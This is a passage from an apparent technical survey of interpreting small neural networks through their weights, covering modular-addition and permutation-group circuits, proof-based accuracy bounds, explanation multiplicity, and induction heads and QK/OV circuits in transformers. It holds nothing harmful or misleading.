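Someone choosing between the algorithms by fitting the logits would therefore have picked the clock for a network whose hidden layer mainly carries out the pizza algorithm. Analyzing the weights corrected a misleading impression from the outputs, even though the outputs covered every possible input. The pattern is also common. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random starts, and in 100 of them each unit's input and output weights had the same main frequency. These 100 networks had 358 main frequencies in total, and the hidden layer approximated the integral to within about 10% for 82% of those frequencies.

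### One algorithm or several

McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. With the ordinary theorem, a problem modulo 91 can be split into problems modulo 7 and modulo 13. For example, if the answer leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, the only number from 0 to 90 that meets both conditions. Each condition selects a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and the answer is the number in both sets.

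A prime modulus such as 59 cannot be broken up in this way. McCracken and colleagues replace the exact sets with approximate cosets, sets of numbers that lie close together on one of the network's circles. At frequency 17 modulo 59, the neighbors of 0 are 7 and 52, so an approximate coset around 0 might be 45, 52, 0, 7 and 14. Each hidden unit responds to one such set, and sets from a few frequencies overlap most strongly at the correct answer.

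They found the required waves in the first hidden layer of networks with fixed attention, ordinary attention and no attention. In many of the networks without attention, replacing the hidden units with fitted waves did not reduce accuracy. With modulus 66, which has exact cosets, networks tended to use the frequencies that produce them more often than other frequencies. This last result is good evidence for the comparison with the Chinese remainder theorem, because networks could contain waves without using those frequencies more often.

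The proposal redescribes the rivalry at a higher level more than it resolves it. McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to a standard graph-search method that can be implemented with different data structures, and they allow that clock and pizza circuits may differ greatly in their details. They also prove that any first-layer unit of the assumed wave form responds only on an approximate coset containing the correct answer. Once an analyst has found the waves, the abstract description therefore follows for either algorithm and cannot help to choose between them. It also does not imply that 30 + 4 is a difficult pair for one circle of a pizza network, which is the kind of detail that can be essential to a claim about unusual inputs.

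In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), who include several of the same researchers, go further and argue that the clock circuit does not occur naturally at all. Suppose the two numbers are at angles A and B on a circle, and a hidden unit shifts both by the same phase φ. Its input is then cos(A + φ) + cos(B + φ), which equals (cos A + cos B) cos φ − (sin A + sin B) sin φ. The unit depends on A and B only through the two sums in parentheses, which are twice the coordinates of the midpoint between the two points. The pizza algorithm starts from this midpoint, whereas in the clock circuit the attention layer would already have computed the cosine and sine of A + B.

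They tested this on the trained clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. For the hidden units at one frequency, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance in their inputs, and the inputs formed the disc of midpoints that the pizza algorithm predicts. Across hundreds of other networks, those with fixed attention were almost indistinguishable from those with ordinary attention when compared by which pairs activated their hidden units most strongly.

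This is strong evidence that many supposed clock networks begin by averaging, but it does not explain why their logits depend so much less on *a* − *b*. Secondary waves like those Yip and colleagues found could be responsible, but their analysis covered only networks with fixed attention. The simple wave model also does not account for the multiplication that Nanda and colleagues found in two attention heads. The most likely explanation is that most of these networks share the averaging step but correct its weakness in different ways, and that some also multiply in the attention layer.

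Networks that receive the two numbers through separate weights can avoid the weakness. Their hidden units can shift the two waves by different phases, as in Gromov's construction, and so retain more information than the midpoint. *Grokking Can Be Steered* measured a distance irrelevance of at least 0.976 in networks with separate inputs and concluded that they do not use the pizza algorithm. That conclusion is reasonable, but a high score does not establish that a network uses the clock circuit in the strict sense.

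### An algorithm that the outputs do not show

In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained networks of this kind to add modulo 97, using one hidden layer of 256 ReLU units. When Swaroop corrupted 30% of the training answers, the networks memorized the training data but got only 0.40% of the other pairs right, less than the 1% expected from guessing.

Swaroop then took the main frequency and phases from each unit's weights and built a new network from them. The input weights became square waves, which jump between +1 and −1, and the output weights became cosines. All the waves had the same height, and there were no biases. Without further training, these idealized networks averaged 95.8% accuracy on unseen pairs over 15 runs. The same procedure gave about 1% when applied to random weights, so the procedure alone does not produce the high accuracy.

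However, the analyst's procedure supplies much of the algorithm. Swaroop also built networks from scratch with evenly distributed frequencies and random phases that follow Gromov's rule. With 256 units, these reached 98.5%, so the particular phases matter little as long as they add up correctly and the frequencies match. In the networks trained on corrupted answers, the units with strong waves had almost exactly these properties, which shows that training had produced a real regularity in the weights.

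Restoring the learned wave heights and biases barely changed the accuracy of the idealized networks. The low accuracy of the trained networks must therefore come mainly from what remains of their weights after removing the main waves, which presumably stores the memorized answers. An analyst who checked only the frequencies and phases would expect these networks to add well, but they fail on almost every unseen pair. The weights contain the algorithm, but it does not explain how the networks produce their outputs. The altered miniature from the first section had a similar problem on a smaller scale, because an extra unit sometimes overrode its intact subtraction circuit. A bound that covered all the weights would expose the mistake, since no valid guarantee of accuracy could exceed 0.40%.

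A behavioral test would miss something too, because the networks would appear to have learned nothing about addition. Swaroop applied the same procedure to networks trained on correct answers, at the point when they had just memorized the training data. These networks got none of the unseen pairs right, while their idealized versions got 85%. With further training, the real networks became almost perfect. Their weights had contained evidence of the ability before it appeared in their outputs, although the networks trained on heavily corrupted answers never acquired it.

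The method can also fail to find an algorithm that works. When Swaroop replaced the ReLU with tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, the trained networks got 99.6% of the unseen pairs right, but the idealized versions got 0.8%. Many output phases in these networks differ from the sum of the input phases by half a turn, and Swaroop concludes that the networks use a somewhat different algorithm.

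## Permutation groups: three accounts of the same networks

Chughtai and colleagues based their general algorithm for groups mainly on a network that combines permutations (reorderings) of five objects. Two other teams later analyzed networks with the same design and task and came to different conclusions. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, described another algorithm. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found structure that both earlier teams had missed, and used proofs to measure how completely an explanation accounts for a network.

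### Groups, cosets and representations

If three objects are in a row, ABC, swapping the first two places and then the last two gives BCA. Doing the same swaps in the opposite order gives CAB, so the order matters, unlike in addition. The six permutations of three objects form a group because performing one after another always gives one of the six, one of them changes nothing, and each can be undone by one of the six.

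A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group. The permutation that changes nothing and the one that swaps places 1 and 2 form a subgroup, because both leave place 3 alone. Following each of them with the same permutation produces a coset. The six permutations form three such cosets, and the two permutations in each coset send the object in place 3 to the same place. If the added permutation comes first instead, the same object ends up in place 3 under both permutations in a coset.

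A representation assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the permutations. If three objects are placed at the corners of an equilateral triangle, every permutation of them is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a 2×2 matrix can describe. A simpler representation, called the sign, assigns +1 to permutations made from an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. Both are irreducible, meaning they can't be split into smaller representations. As Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sequential Group Composition*, every other representation is built from irreducible ones, which for modular addition are the Fourier waves.

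The network takes two permutations of five objects, *x* and *y*, and has to identify *xy*, the result of applying *y* first and then *x*. Five objects have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 possible input pairs. The network's one hidden layer has 128 units. Each unit looks up one number for *x* and another for *y*, adds them, applies a ReLU and adds a multiple of the result to each of the 120 logits. Three tables of 120 numbers per unit, plus a constant for each logit, therefore describe the whole network, and an analyst can calculate the tables from the weights.

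### Multiplying matrices

In the algorithm that Chughtai and colleagues proposed, the network looks up the matrices for *x* and *y* and multiplies them. For each possible answer *c*, it then multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes *c* and adds up the diagonal entries. This sum, called the trace, is the logit for *c*. If *c* is correct, the final matrix is the identity, which has the largest possible trace. With the triangle's 2×2 matrices, the correct answer scores 2, three wrong answers score 0 and the other two score −1.

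Their main evidence from the weights was that the tables involve only two of the group's representations, the sign and the standard representation, a set of 4×4 matrices that is the five-object version of the triangle. The input tables could have varied in 120 independent ways, but 17 numbers, the sign and the 16 matrix entries, account for almost all their variation. The same 17 numbers account for 94% of the variation in the output tables.

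They also ran the network and examined its activations. Seven units dealt with the sign representation, 119 with the standard representation, and two were always off. In the units for the standard representation, only 11% of the variation followed the entries of the product matrix, and most of the rest followed the matrices of the separate inputs. But deleting the product-matrix component raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than the 4.79 that results from giving every answer equal probability, while deleting the components for the separate inputs had no effect.

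This shows that the hidden layer contains the information the algorithm needs, but not how the layer produces it. Chughtai and colleagues did not explain how units that only add two numbers and apply a ReLU could multiply matrices. Nanda and colleagues had left the same gap in their account of modular addition.

### Sorting permutations by cosets

Stander and colleagues started with individual units. They noticed that one unit's numbers for the left input took only a few distinct values, which matched the cosets of a subgroup. They then compared every unit with all 156 subgroups of the five-object group. Across 128 networks, most units were almost constant on each coset of some subgroup, with less than a millionth of their variation occurring within cosets.

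One type of unit detects whether *xy* moves the object in place 5 to place 1. The first step, *y*, moves this object to some place *k*. The second step, *x*, moves the object in some place *m* to place 1. The object therefore gets from 5 to 1 exactly when *k* = *m*. The unit's table for *x* contains 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on *m*, and its table for *y* contains the same numbers with opposite signs, depending on *k*, so the two numbers add up to zero exactly when *k* = *m*.

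A positive sum activates the unit, which means the object cannot have gone from 5 to 1. The output weights then favor answers that send it elsewhere. The ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so another unit with reversed signs has to cover those cases. Together, the 25 combinations of starting and final place identify the permutation.

Stander and colleagues argued that this explains most of the evidence for matrix multiplication, and reported that they could not reproduce the rest. Apart from the sign, they found no matrices stored in the weights and no evidence that the hidden layer multiplied any. The logits, for example, are consistent with both algorithms. In the standard representation, a permutation's trace is the number of objects it leaves in place, minus one. The matrix algorithm therefore scores an answer *c* by the number of objects that *xy* and *c* send to the same place, minus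 one. Counting the cosets that *xy* and *c* share gives the same scores apart from the constant, so fitting the logits cannot show which algorithm the network uses.

To test their own account, they removed every unit that did not match any coset structure, and accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128 networks. They also made changes whose effects they had predicted. Reversing the signs in one input table should stop the numbers from cancelling, for instance, while reversing both should do no harm. The predictions held. But Wu and colleagues later made the same changes to 128 networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups except the trivial ones, so these networks cannot be using the coset algorithm. The results went in the same direction:

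| Change to the network | Accuracy, permutations of five objects | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the two input tables | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the signs of the left table | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both tables | 100% | 99.69% |
| Add noise with an average of +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

The coset account also correctly predicted that replacing the ReLU with an absolute value would reduce the loss, but the replacement reduced the loss in the modular networks too. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, yet passing them was weak evidence for it because networks with a different algorithm also pass them.

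### Vectors that the representation permutes

Wu and colleagues concluded that both earlier teams had described individual units correctly. Each unit's tables come from a single representation and are constant on cosets. Neither team had explained how the units fit together.

An invented network for three objects shows the mechanism they found. It has nine hidden units, one for each combination of starting place and final place, and assigns the values 1, 0 and −1 to places 1, 2 and 3. As before, *y* moves the object from the starting place to place *k*, and *x* moves an object from place *m* to the final place. The unit's activation is the value of *m* minus the value of *k*, or 0 if this is negative. Suppose *y* swaps places 1 and 2, and *x* then swaps places 2 and 3. The activations are:

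| | To place 1 | To place 2 | To place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From place 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| From place 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| From place 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Each possible answer consists of three moves, and the three corresponding activations reduce its logit by their sum. The correct answer, which moves 1 to 3, 2 to 1 and 3 to 2, loses 0. The answer that leaves everything in place loses 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, and the other four lose 1, 1, 2 and 2. Other inputs change the table, but the correct answer always loses 0 and the wrong ones lose 1, 1, 2, 2 and 2.

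In terms of representations, the three values are the positions of the triangle's corners along a fixed direction. The 2×2 matrices move corners to corners, and Wu and colleagues call any set of vectors that a representation permutes in this way a ρ-set. For the standard representation of five objects, the set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Each hidden unit corresponds to a pair of these vectors, and all the units in a circuit use the same direction. Each unit only compares two numbers, which fits Stander and colleagues' finding that no separate step multiplies matrices. The miniature also gives unequal penalties to the three answers that are one swap away from the correct one, whereas the trace formula scores them all the same. Such differences may be part of why the trace formula left 15% of the variance in the logits unexplained.

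Wu and colleagues found this structure almost entirely by analyzing the weights. They fitted a matrix to each table and noticed that every matrix was a product of two vectors. One vector was nearly the same for all units of a representation. The other vectors fell into tight clusters, and the representation permuted the cluster centers. But Wu and colleagues needed to know the group and which token stood for which permutation. They also guessed one of the relations between the matrices from the circuit that Yip and colleagues had found for modular addition.

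The account also explains a puzzling result from Chughtai and colleagues, who trained 50 networks and found that the standard representation appeared much more often than another whose matrices are the same size. A complete circuit needs 25 units for the standard representation, whose smallest ρ-set has 5 vectors, but 100 units for the other, whose smallest ρ-set has 10. Ranking all the representations by the size of their smallest ρ-set, from smallest to largest, also ranks them from most to least often learned.

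He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain part of the structure in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*. They prove that training drives each unit toward a single irreducible representation, with matrices that are products of two vectors and are aligned across the layers. The theorem relies on much the same idealizations as their proof for modular addition. For groups in which the order of composition matters, it treats each unit separately, so it does not show that the units will form complete ρ-sets. Nobody can yet predict in general which representations a particular network will learn, which *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists as an open problem.

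### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Wu and colleagues compared explanations by giving them to a verifier, a program that takes a network's weights, the group and a written explanation, and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The bound must be valid even if the explanation is wrong. Otherwise, someone could get a perfect bound just by writing that the network is always right. Two verifiers need no explanation. One always returns 0%, which is valid but uninformative, and the other runs the network on all 14,400 pairs and returns the exact accuracy. A good explanation should allow a verifier to get close to the exact figure with less computation than running every pair.

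The verifier for the ρ-set account works as follows.

1. It builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly, after checking that the vectors really form ρ-sets.
2. It calculates how far the correct answer leads in the idealized network. The lead is the same for every input, as in the miniature, so one run is enough.
3. For each input pair, it calculates a limit on how much the differences between the real and idealized weights could reduce this lead.
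4. It counts the pairs for which the lead is larger than this limit. The real network must answer these correctly.

The third step still requires running much of the network on every input pair. For each pair, the verifier computes the hidden activations and the logit of the correct answer. This takes less computation than brute force because the verifier bounds the other 119 logits using the sizes of the weights instead of computing them. Wu and colleagues also derive a cruder bound that needs no separate calculation for each pair.

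They trained 100 networks on permutations of five objects. The ρ-set verifier returned a bound of at least 95% for 45 of them. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. These times exclude finding the explanation, which is a fragile process. They repeated it several times for each network and kept the version that gave the highest bound, which is legitimate because every bound is valid.

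The verifier for the coset account returned a bound of 0% every time. A unit's table being constant on cosets does not determine the table's values or the size of the output weights. The verifier had to use the worst case for everything the account left open, and the resulting error allowance exceeded the correct answer's lead. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been harsher than necessary, since there is no automatic way to turn an informal explanation into a bound. The vacuous bound therefore shows that this attempt at a proof failed, but it is not strong evidence that the explanation is false.

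The ρ-set account also failed for many networks. Its bounds were mostly close to either 0% or 100% and averaged 50.4%, although the networks were almost perfectly accurate. Of the 100 networks, 45 departed from the account in one of two ways. In some, the direction that all units should share varied between units. These networks had larger weights and a higher loss, which suggests that training had settled on a poor solution. In others, some of the required pairs of vectors were missing. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum with fewer terms, much as the modular networks approximate an integral. Such departures were more common with a 60-element group of permutations, occurring in 78% of networks.

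All of these networks still matched both earlier descriptions of individual units. Without the attempt at a proof, Wu and colleagues might have believed they understood the networks.

### Complete explanations and unique ones

The verifiers showed that the ρ-set account is more complete than the coset account, but not that it is the only correct way to describe the networks. The two earlier descriptions were compatible. Wu and colleagues prove that a table comes from one representation and is constant on cosets exactly when it has the form their account requires. Their advance was to describe how the tables of different units are related.

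Even that can be restated without vectors or matrices, as the miniature above does with only places and three values. A verifier given the five-object version of this description could build the same idealized network and return the same bound, so its result would not show whether the network "really" represents geometry or places, if there is any difference. The clock and the pizza, by contrast, could be told apart because they gave different logits for some inputs.

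In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues studied how often several explanations fit the same network. They trained networks on simple logical functions such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The networks were small enough for them to list every candidate explanation and count how many passed the field's usual tests.

One strategy for explaining a network is to find a circuit, a part of the network that produces the right outputs by itself, and then interpret its units as logical operations. In one XOR network, 85 different circuits made no errors, and each had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. A second strategy is to start with an algorithm, look for activations that correspond to its steps, and overwrite them to see whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. This produced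 159 perfect matches. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with the size of the network.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so many parts of a network can easily reproduce it, and some of the explanations may differ only in minor details. An account that has to match all the weights closely, like the idealized networks in the proofs, allows fewer alternatives. But the experiment shows that an explanation can pass the standard tests perfectly and still be only one of thousands.

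Méloux and colleagues also discuss a pragmatic reply, that an explanation need not be unique if its purpose is to predict or control a system. This is convincing for a bound on accuracy, which is valid even if another explanation would give a different bound. It is less convincing for a claim that particular units store a goal, because two explanations that match on every tested input could locate the goal in different units and predict different behavior on other inputs or after someone edits those units.

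Later studies of language models give mixed evidence on whether such alternatives are interchangeable. In models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that circuits with different parts performed the same function, which supports the pragmatic reply. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that the alternative circuits it measured were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of units in models from three families. Alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. The study also reached opposite conclusions about whether the same units mattered, depending on whether it set them to zero or replaced their activations with ones from other inputs.

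## Attention-only language models read through their weight matrices

The networks for adding numbers and combining permutations have at most 14,400 possible inputs. A language model predicts the next token from a long sequence of tokens, and there are far too many possible sequences to try them all. Elhage and colleagues made the first extended attempt to understand such models mainly by multiplying out their weight matrices. They trained small models with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and no MLP layers. One had no attention layers, and others had one or two, typically with 12 heads per layer. Apart from a normalization step, the only non-linear operation in these models is turning attention scores into an attention pattern. Everything else is multiplication by fixed matrices, which an analyst can do in advance for all tokens.

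### Two tables for each attention head

An attention head moves information from one token, the source, to the same or a later token, the destination. The query matrix W_Q and the key matrix W_K determine how strongly the destination attends to the source. The value matrix W_V and the output matrix W_O determine what the destination receives. If the destination's list of numbers is x_d and the source's is x_s, then:

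- attention score = (W_Q x_d) · (W_K x_s) = x_dᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_s
- addition to the destination's list = W_O W_V x_s, multiplied by the source's share of the attention

In a one-layer model, both lists come straight from the embedding W_E, leaving aside the tokens' positions. An analyst can therefore multiply by the embedding in advance, and can follow the head's output through the unembedding W_U to the logits. This gives two tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary:

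- The query-key (QK) circuit, W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E, contains a score for each pair of destination and source tokens.
- The output-value (OV) circuit, W_U W_O W_V W_E, contains the amount that full attention to each source token would add to each logit.

An invented model with a vocabulary of "dear", "Ann" and "Bob" shows the multiplication. It has one head and keeps four numbers for each token.

1. The embedding turns "dear" into (0, 0, 1, 0), "Ann" into (1, 1, 0, 0) and "Bob" into (−1, 1, 0, 0).
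2. The query weights (0, 0, 2, 0) give "dear" a query of 2 and the names a query of 0. The key weights (0, 1, 0, 0) give "dear" a key of 0 and the names a key of 1. The score is the query times the key.
3. The value weights (1, 0, 0, 0) give "Ann" a value of 1, "Bob" −1 and "dear" 0. The output weights write three times this value into slot 4.
4. The unembedding computes the logit for "Ann" as slot 3 plus slot 4, the logit for "Bob" as slot 3 minus slot 4, and the logit for "dear" as slot 2.

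The QK table is:

| Destination | Source "dear" | Source "Ann" | Source "Bob" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dear" | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| "Ann" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Bob" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The OV table is:

| Source | Logit for "dear" | Logit for "Ann" | Logit for "Bob" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dear" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Ann" | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| "Bob" | 0 | −3 | 3 |

Suppose the text so far is "dear Bob dear". The scores from the last token are 0, 2 and 0. A function called softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives "Bob" 79% of the attention. The head therefore adds about 2.4 to the logit for "Bob" and subtracts 2.4 from the logit for "Ann". The last token also adds 1 to the logits for both names without going through the head. The final logits are 3.4 for "Bob", 0 for "dear" and −1.4 for "Ann".

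So the logits are the sum of two terms, one from the direct path and one from the path through the head. Rewriting a model as a sum over all paths from its input tokens to its logits is called path expansion.

### Word pairs and skip-trigrams

A model with no attention layer has only the direct path. Its table approximates, on a logarithmic scale, how often one token follows another in the training text. Larger models also have a direct path, which often supplies word pairs that no general rule covers, such as "Barack" and "Obama".

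A one-layer model adds a QK and an OV table for each head. Together they describe what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, which are patterns of three tokens: a source somewhere earlier in the text, the current token, and the next token that becomes more likely. In the invented model, "Bob … dear → Bob" is a skip-trigram. Elhage and colleagues searched the real tables for the largest entries and found that most heads were largely used for copying. Some of the copying compensated for quirks in how the model splits text into tokens. "Ralph" is a single token after a space but otherwise splits into "R" and "alph", and some heads attend from "R" back to an earlier " Ralph" and predict "alph".

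Other entries make sense only to someone who knows the relevant fact, such as "Israel … K → nes", which depends on knowing that Israel's parliament is the Knesset. Because the tables cover all possible tokens, they can serve as a starting point for proofs about small attention-only networks.

The tables also predict mistakes. The QK table depends on the source and current tokens, and the OV table depends on the source and next tokens, so neither depends on all three. A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must therefore also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in their models' tables. Reading weights can add to testing here, since a tester would have little reason to try these particular phrases. But an error in one head's tables doesn't guarantee a wrong prediction, because the direct path or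 another head can outweigh it. Elhage and colleagues did not measure how much the errors worsened the model's predictions.

### The eigenvalue test for copying

With 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, so reading the largest entries covers only a tiny fraction of the table. Elhage and colleagues used eigenvectors to summarize a whole OV table. An eigenvector is a combination of tokens that the table only multiplies by a constant, called the eigenvalue. In the invented model, the table multiplies the combination "Ann minus Bob" by 6, so its eigenvalue is 6. A positive eigenvalue means, roughly, that a group of tokens raises its own logits, which copying requires.

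A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. In the trained one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads had strongly positive eigenvalues, which agreed with what the researchers saw in the tables. The test takes little compute because each head passes information through only 64 dimensions, so the analyst can get the same non-zero eigenvalues from a 64×64 matrix. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a one-layer model with two heads and identified one of them as a copying head.

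However, positive eigenvalues do not prove that a head copies. Suppose attending to "Ann" adds −1 to the logit for "Ann" and 3 to the logit for "Bob", while attending to "Bob" adds −2 and 4. This head favors "Bob" whichever name it attends to, yet its eigenvalues are 1 and 2. The eigenvalues sum to the total that tokens add to their own logits, so positive eigenvalues show only that tokens raise their own logits on average. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this but still treat the test as strong evidence of copying. Copying also has no single right definition. In somewhat larger models, they saw heads that copied only gender, number or tense, which helps the model choose the right pronoun or verb form.

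### Two layers and induction heads

With two layers of 12 heads, path expansion gives one direct path, 24 paths through a single head and 144 paths through one head in each layer. More importantly, second-layer heads compute their attention scores from lists that first-layer heads have already altered. A first-layer head can therefore affect a second-layer head through the second head's queries, keys or values, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-, K- and V-composition.

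"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" analyzes a two-layer model in which K-composition produces induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Given the text "dear Bob … dear", it predicts "Bob".

1. A first-layer head attends from each token to the one before it. At "Bob", it writes that the previous token was "dear".
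2. At the second "dear", the induction head's query matches keys that carry this information, so the head attends to "Bob".
3. The head's OV circuit raises the logit of the token it attends to, which is "Bob".

The one-layer model above reaches the same answer more crudely, by attending to any name after "dear". An induction head does not need to have learned that names follow "dear", so it works even for pairs of tokens that never occurred together in training.

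### Evidence from weights, text and ablation

Elhage and colleagues measured composition from the weights. For each pair of heads, they multiplied the matrix the first head writes with by the matrix the second head reads with, and compared the product's size with the sizes of the two factors. Only one first-layer head stood out, and it composed with the keys of several second-layer heads. They then expanded the QK circuits of these second-layer heads to include the first-layer head's output and applied the eigenvalue test. All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both the matching term and the OV circuit. They had chosen these heads for their large composition, but a large matrix need not have positive eigenvalues, so the result is independent evidence for the mechanism.

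Results derived from weights can still be wrong because of programming bugs. The first published composition measurements were wrong because a software library multiplied the matrices in the wrong order, which happened to highlight induction and hide other kinds of composition. The corrected measurements still show the main link, but they also show that two of the induction heads rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the simple three-step account is incomplete for those two heads.

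Much of the remaining evidence came from attention patterns, which can only be observed by running the model. The first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token. On the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the second-layer heads often attended to the token that had followed an earlier copy of the current one. They still attended to the right tokens in a random sequence repeated three times, where normal word statistics are no help, so they are unlikely to depend on familiar phrases.

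In the ablation, a narrower test, Elhage and colleagues recorded the attention patterns, held them fixed and removed the contribution of all 144 paths through two heads. The effect on the loss was small, which justified ignoring those paths. But because the patterns were fixed, the experiment could not show whether K-composition creates them. The evidence for that step comes from the weights and the attention patterns.

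*Induction in Both Directions* (2026) used the opposite order in six language models that fill in masked tokens anywhere in a text. It first used ablation to locate the important heads and form a hypothesis, then examined their weights to explain how they work. Some heads match the token before the gap and others the token after it. The term in which a first-layer head supplies both the query and the key added between 2.7 and 8.3 to the attention score, while every other term stayed below 2.4.

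### Where the multiplication stops

Even for a one-layer model, the full tables are too large for anyone to grasp. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding to that of someone who knows how to query a large database and fully understands its algorithm, but cannot keep all its contents in mind.

Softmax is a second difficulty, because it makes the attention to one token depend on all the others. Suppose the invented model had a fourth token with a score of 6 from "dear" and no effect on the logits. Inserting it before the last word of "dear Bob dear" would take nearly all the attention away from the other tokens, and the head's effect on the logit for "Bob" would drop from 2.4 to 0.05. A list of separate skip-trigrams can't capture this competition, which also lets a one-layer model compute functions that no sum of word-pair and skip-trigram scores can, such as the XOR of two earlier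 tokens.

This competition matters in practice. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, looked for rules of this kind in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model. They used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few recurring patterns, called features. One feature became active at the end of web addresses, except when "twitter" appeared in the text and drew the attention away. More than a quarter of the features in the first layer had an absence rule like this. People who look only at examples that activate a feature can easily miss such a rule.

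Friedman and colleagues described most features fairly well with about 100 skip-trigram-like rules each, though the fit was worse in later layers. Their test was also easy in one respect, because the rules only had to separate a feature's strongest activations from cases where it was completely inactive.

Layer normalization, which most transformers use, rescales a token's list of numbers each time a layer reads it. The scaling depends on the whole list, so the relative importance of different paths can change from one text to another. An analyst can account for this exactly in the first layer. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) did so for GPT-2 in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, splitting each attention score into six terms for the tokens, their positions and combinations of the two. For the word fragment "iens", the token term in one head was highest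 for " sap", the start of "sapiens", out of 50,257 possible tokens. The position terms favored nearby tokens.

Kamoda and colleagues checked the prediction from the position terms against real text. It was right for this head but wrong for another, where the token term was much larger. The weights contained the information needed for both heads, but the position terms alone gave the wrong answer for the second. The method also relies on features of GPT-2 that many newer models lack, such as adding a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding.

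MLP layers are the largest obstacle. They contain about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and their non-linear hidden units prevent an analyst from multiplying the weights together from tokens to logits. In a one-layer model, the weights still show which tokens raise a hidden unit's input and how its output changes the logits. In a deeper model, later MLP layers and attention heads take in the results of earlier MLP layers. Elhage and colleagues therefore expected their method to explain less than the remaining third of a normal model. One response is to use bilinear MLP layers, whose weights an analyst can multiply out.

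### Attention heads in larger models

Parts of the method still work in models with MLP layers. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) calculated OV tables for six language models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They looked for 20 relations, such as a country and its capital, and scored each head by how often the right answer ranked near the top of its table. In Pythia 12B, an open research model, removing the heads with the highest scores for capitals reduced accuracy on capitals from 97% to 0%. Removing the same number of random heads left it at 95%, and removing the capital heads did not reduce accuracy on other tasks. The important heads had been identified from the weights, but confirming their importance required running the model.

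The OV table shows what a head would do with a country's name but not when the head attends to one. Elhelo and Geva leave out the QK circuit, which determines where a head attends, and this matters for some relations. In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation between the scores from the weights and the heads' actual outputs for "word to last letter" was 0.67 when they forced each head to attend only to the word itself, but 0.36 with normal attention. The method also found less in the early layers, possibly because those layers perform operations that pairs of tokens cannot express.

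For later layers, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) uses features instead of tokens, writing attention scores in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as sums over pairs of features. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The attention scores behind this prediction came partly from a feature for names of aunts and uncles, which was active on the earlier "Sally". When the researchers removed this feature from the keys of the relevant heads, the model predicted common names for aunts instead.

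This mechanism resembles the one in the two-layer model, but it matches tokens with similar meanings, not just identical ones. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found a head in the same model that matches tokens by sound. In a poem, it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" and copies the line break. The head differs from an ordinary induction head only in its looser matching, and its OV circuit copies in the same way.

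In deeper layers, the tokens may not explain an attention score. One head attended from "Ivory", in a mention of the Ivory Coast, to the word "a" in a text about a trip to Zambia. Luger and colleagues traced this to an earlier head that had written features related to Zambia at "a", an instance of K-composition. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

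These analyses combine weights with much more observation than the original tables needed. The features come from recorded activations, and researchers label them by the texts in which they are active. A head may also perform several unrelated functions, and some attention behavior may be spread over several heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) investigates this second possibility for attention to the previous token.

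One head that Luger and colleagues studied links the two parts of a year, links the parts of long words, and helps measure line width. The model splits a year such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second part to the first. The interacting features suggested a simple rule for all years from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers ran the model on each of those years, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

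## Proving the accuracy of a network that finds the largest of four numbers

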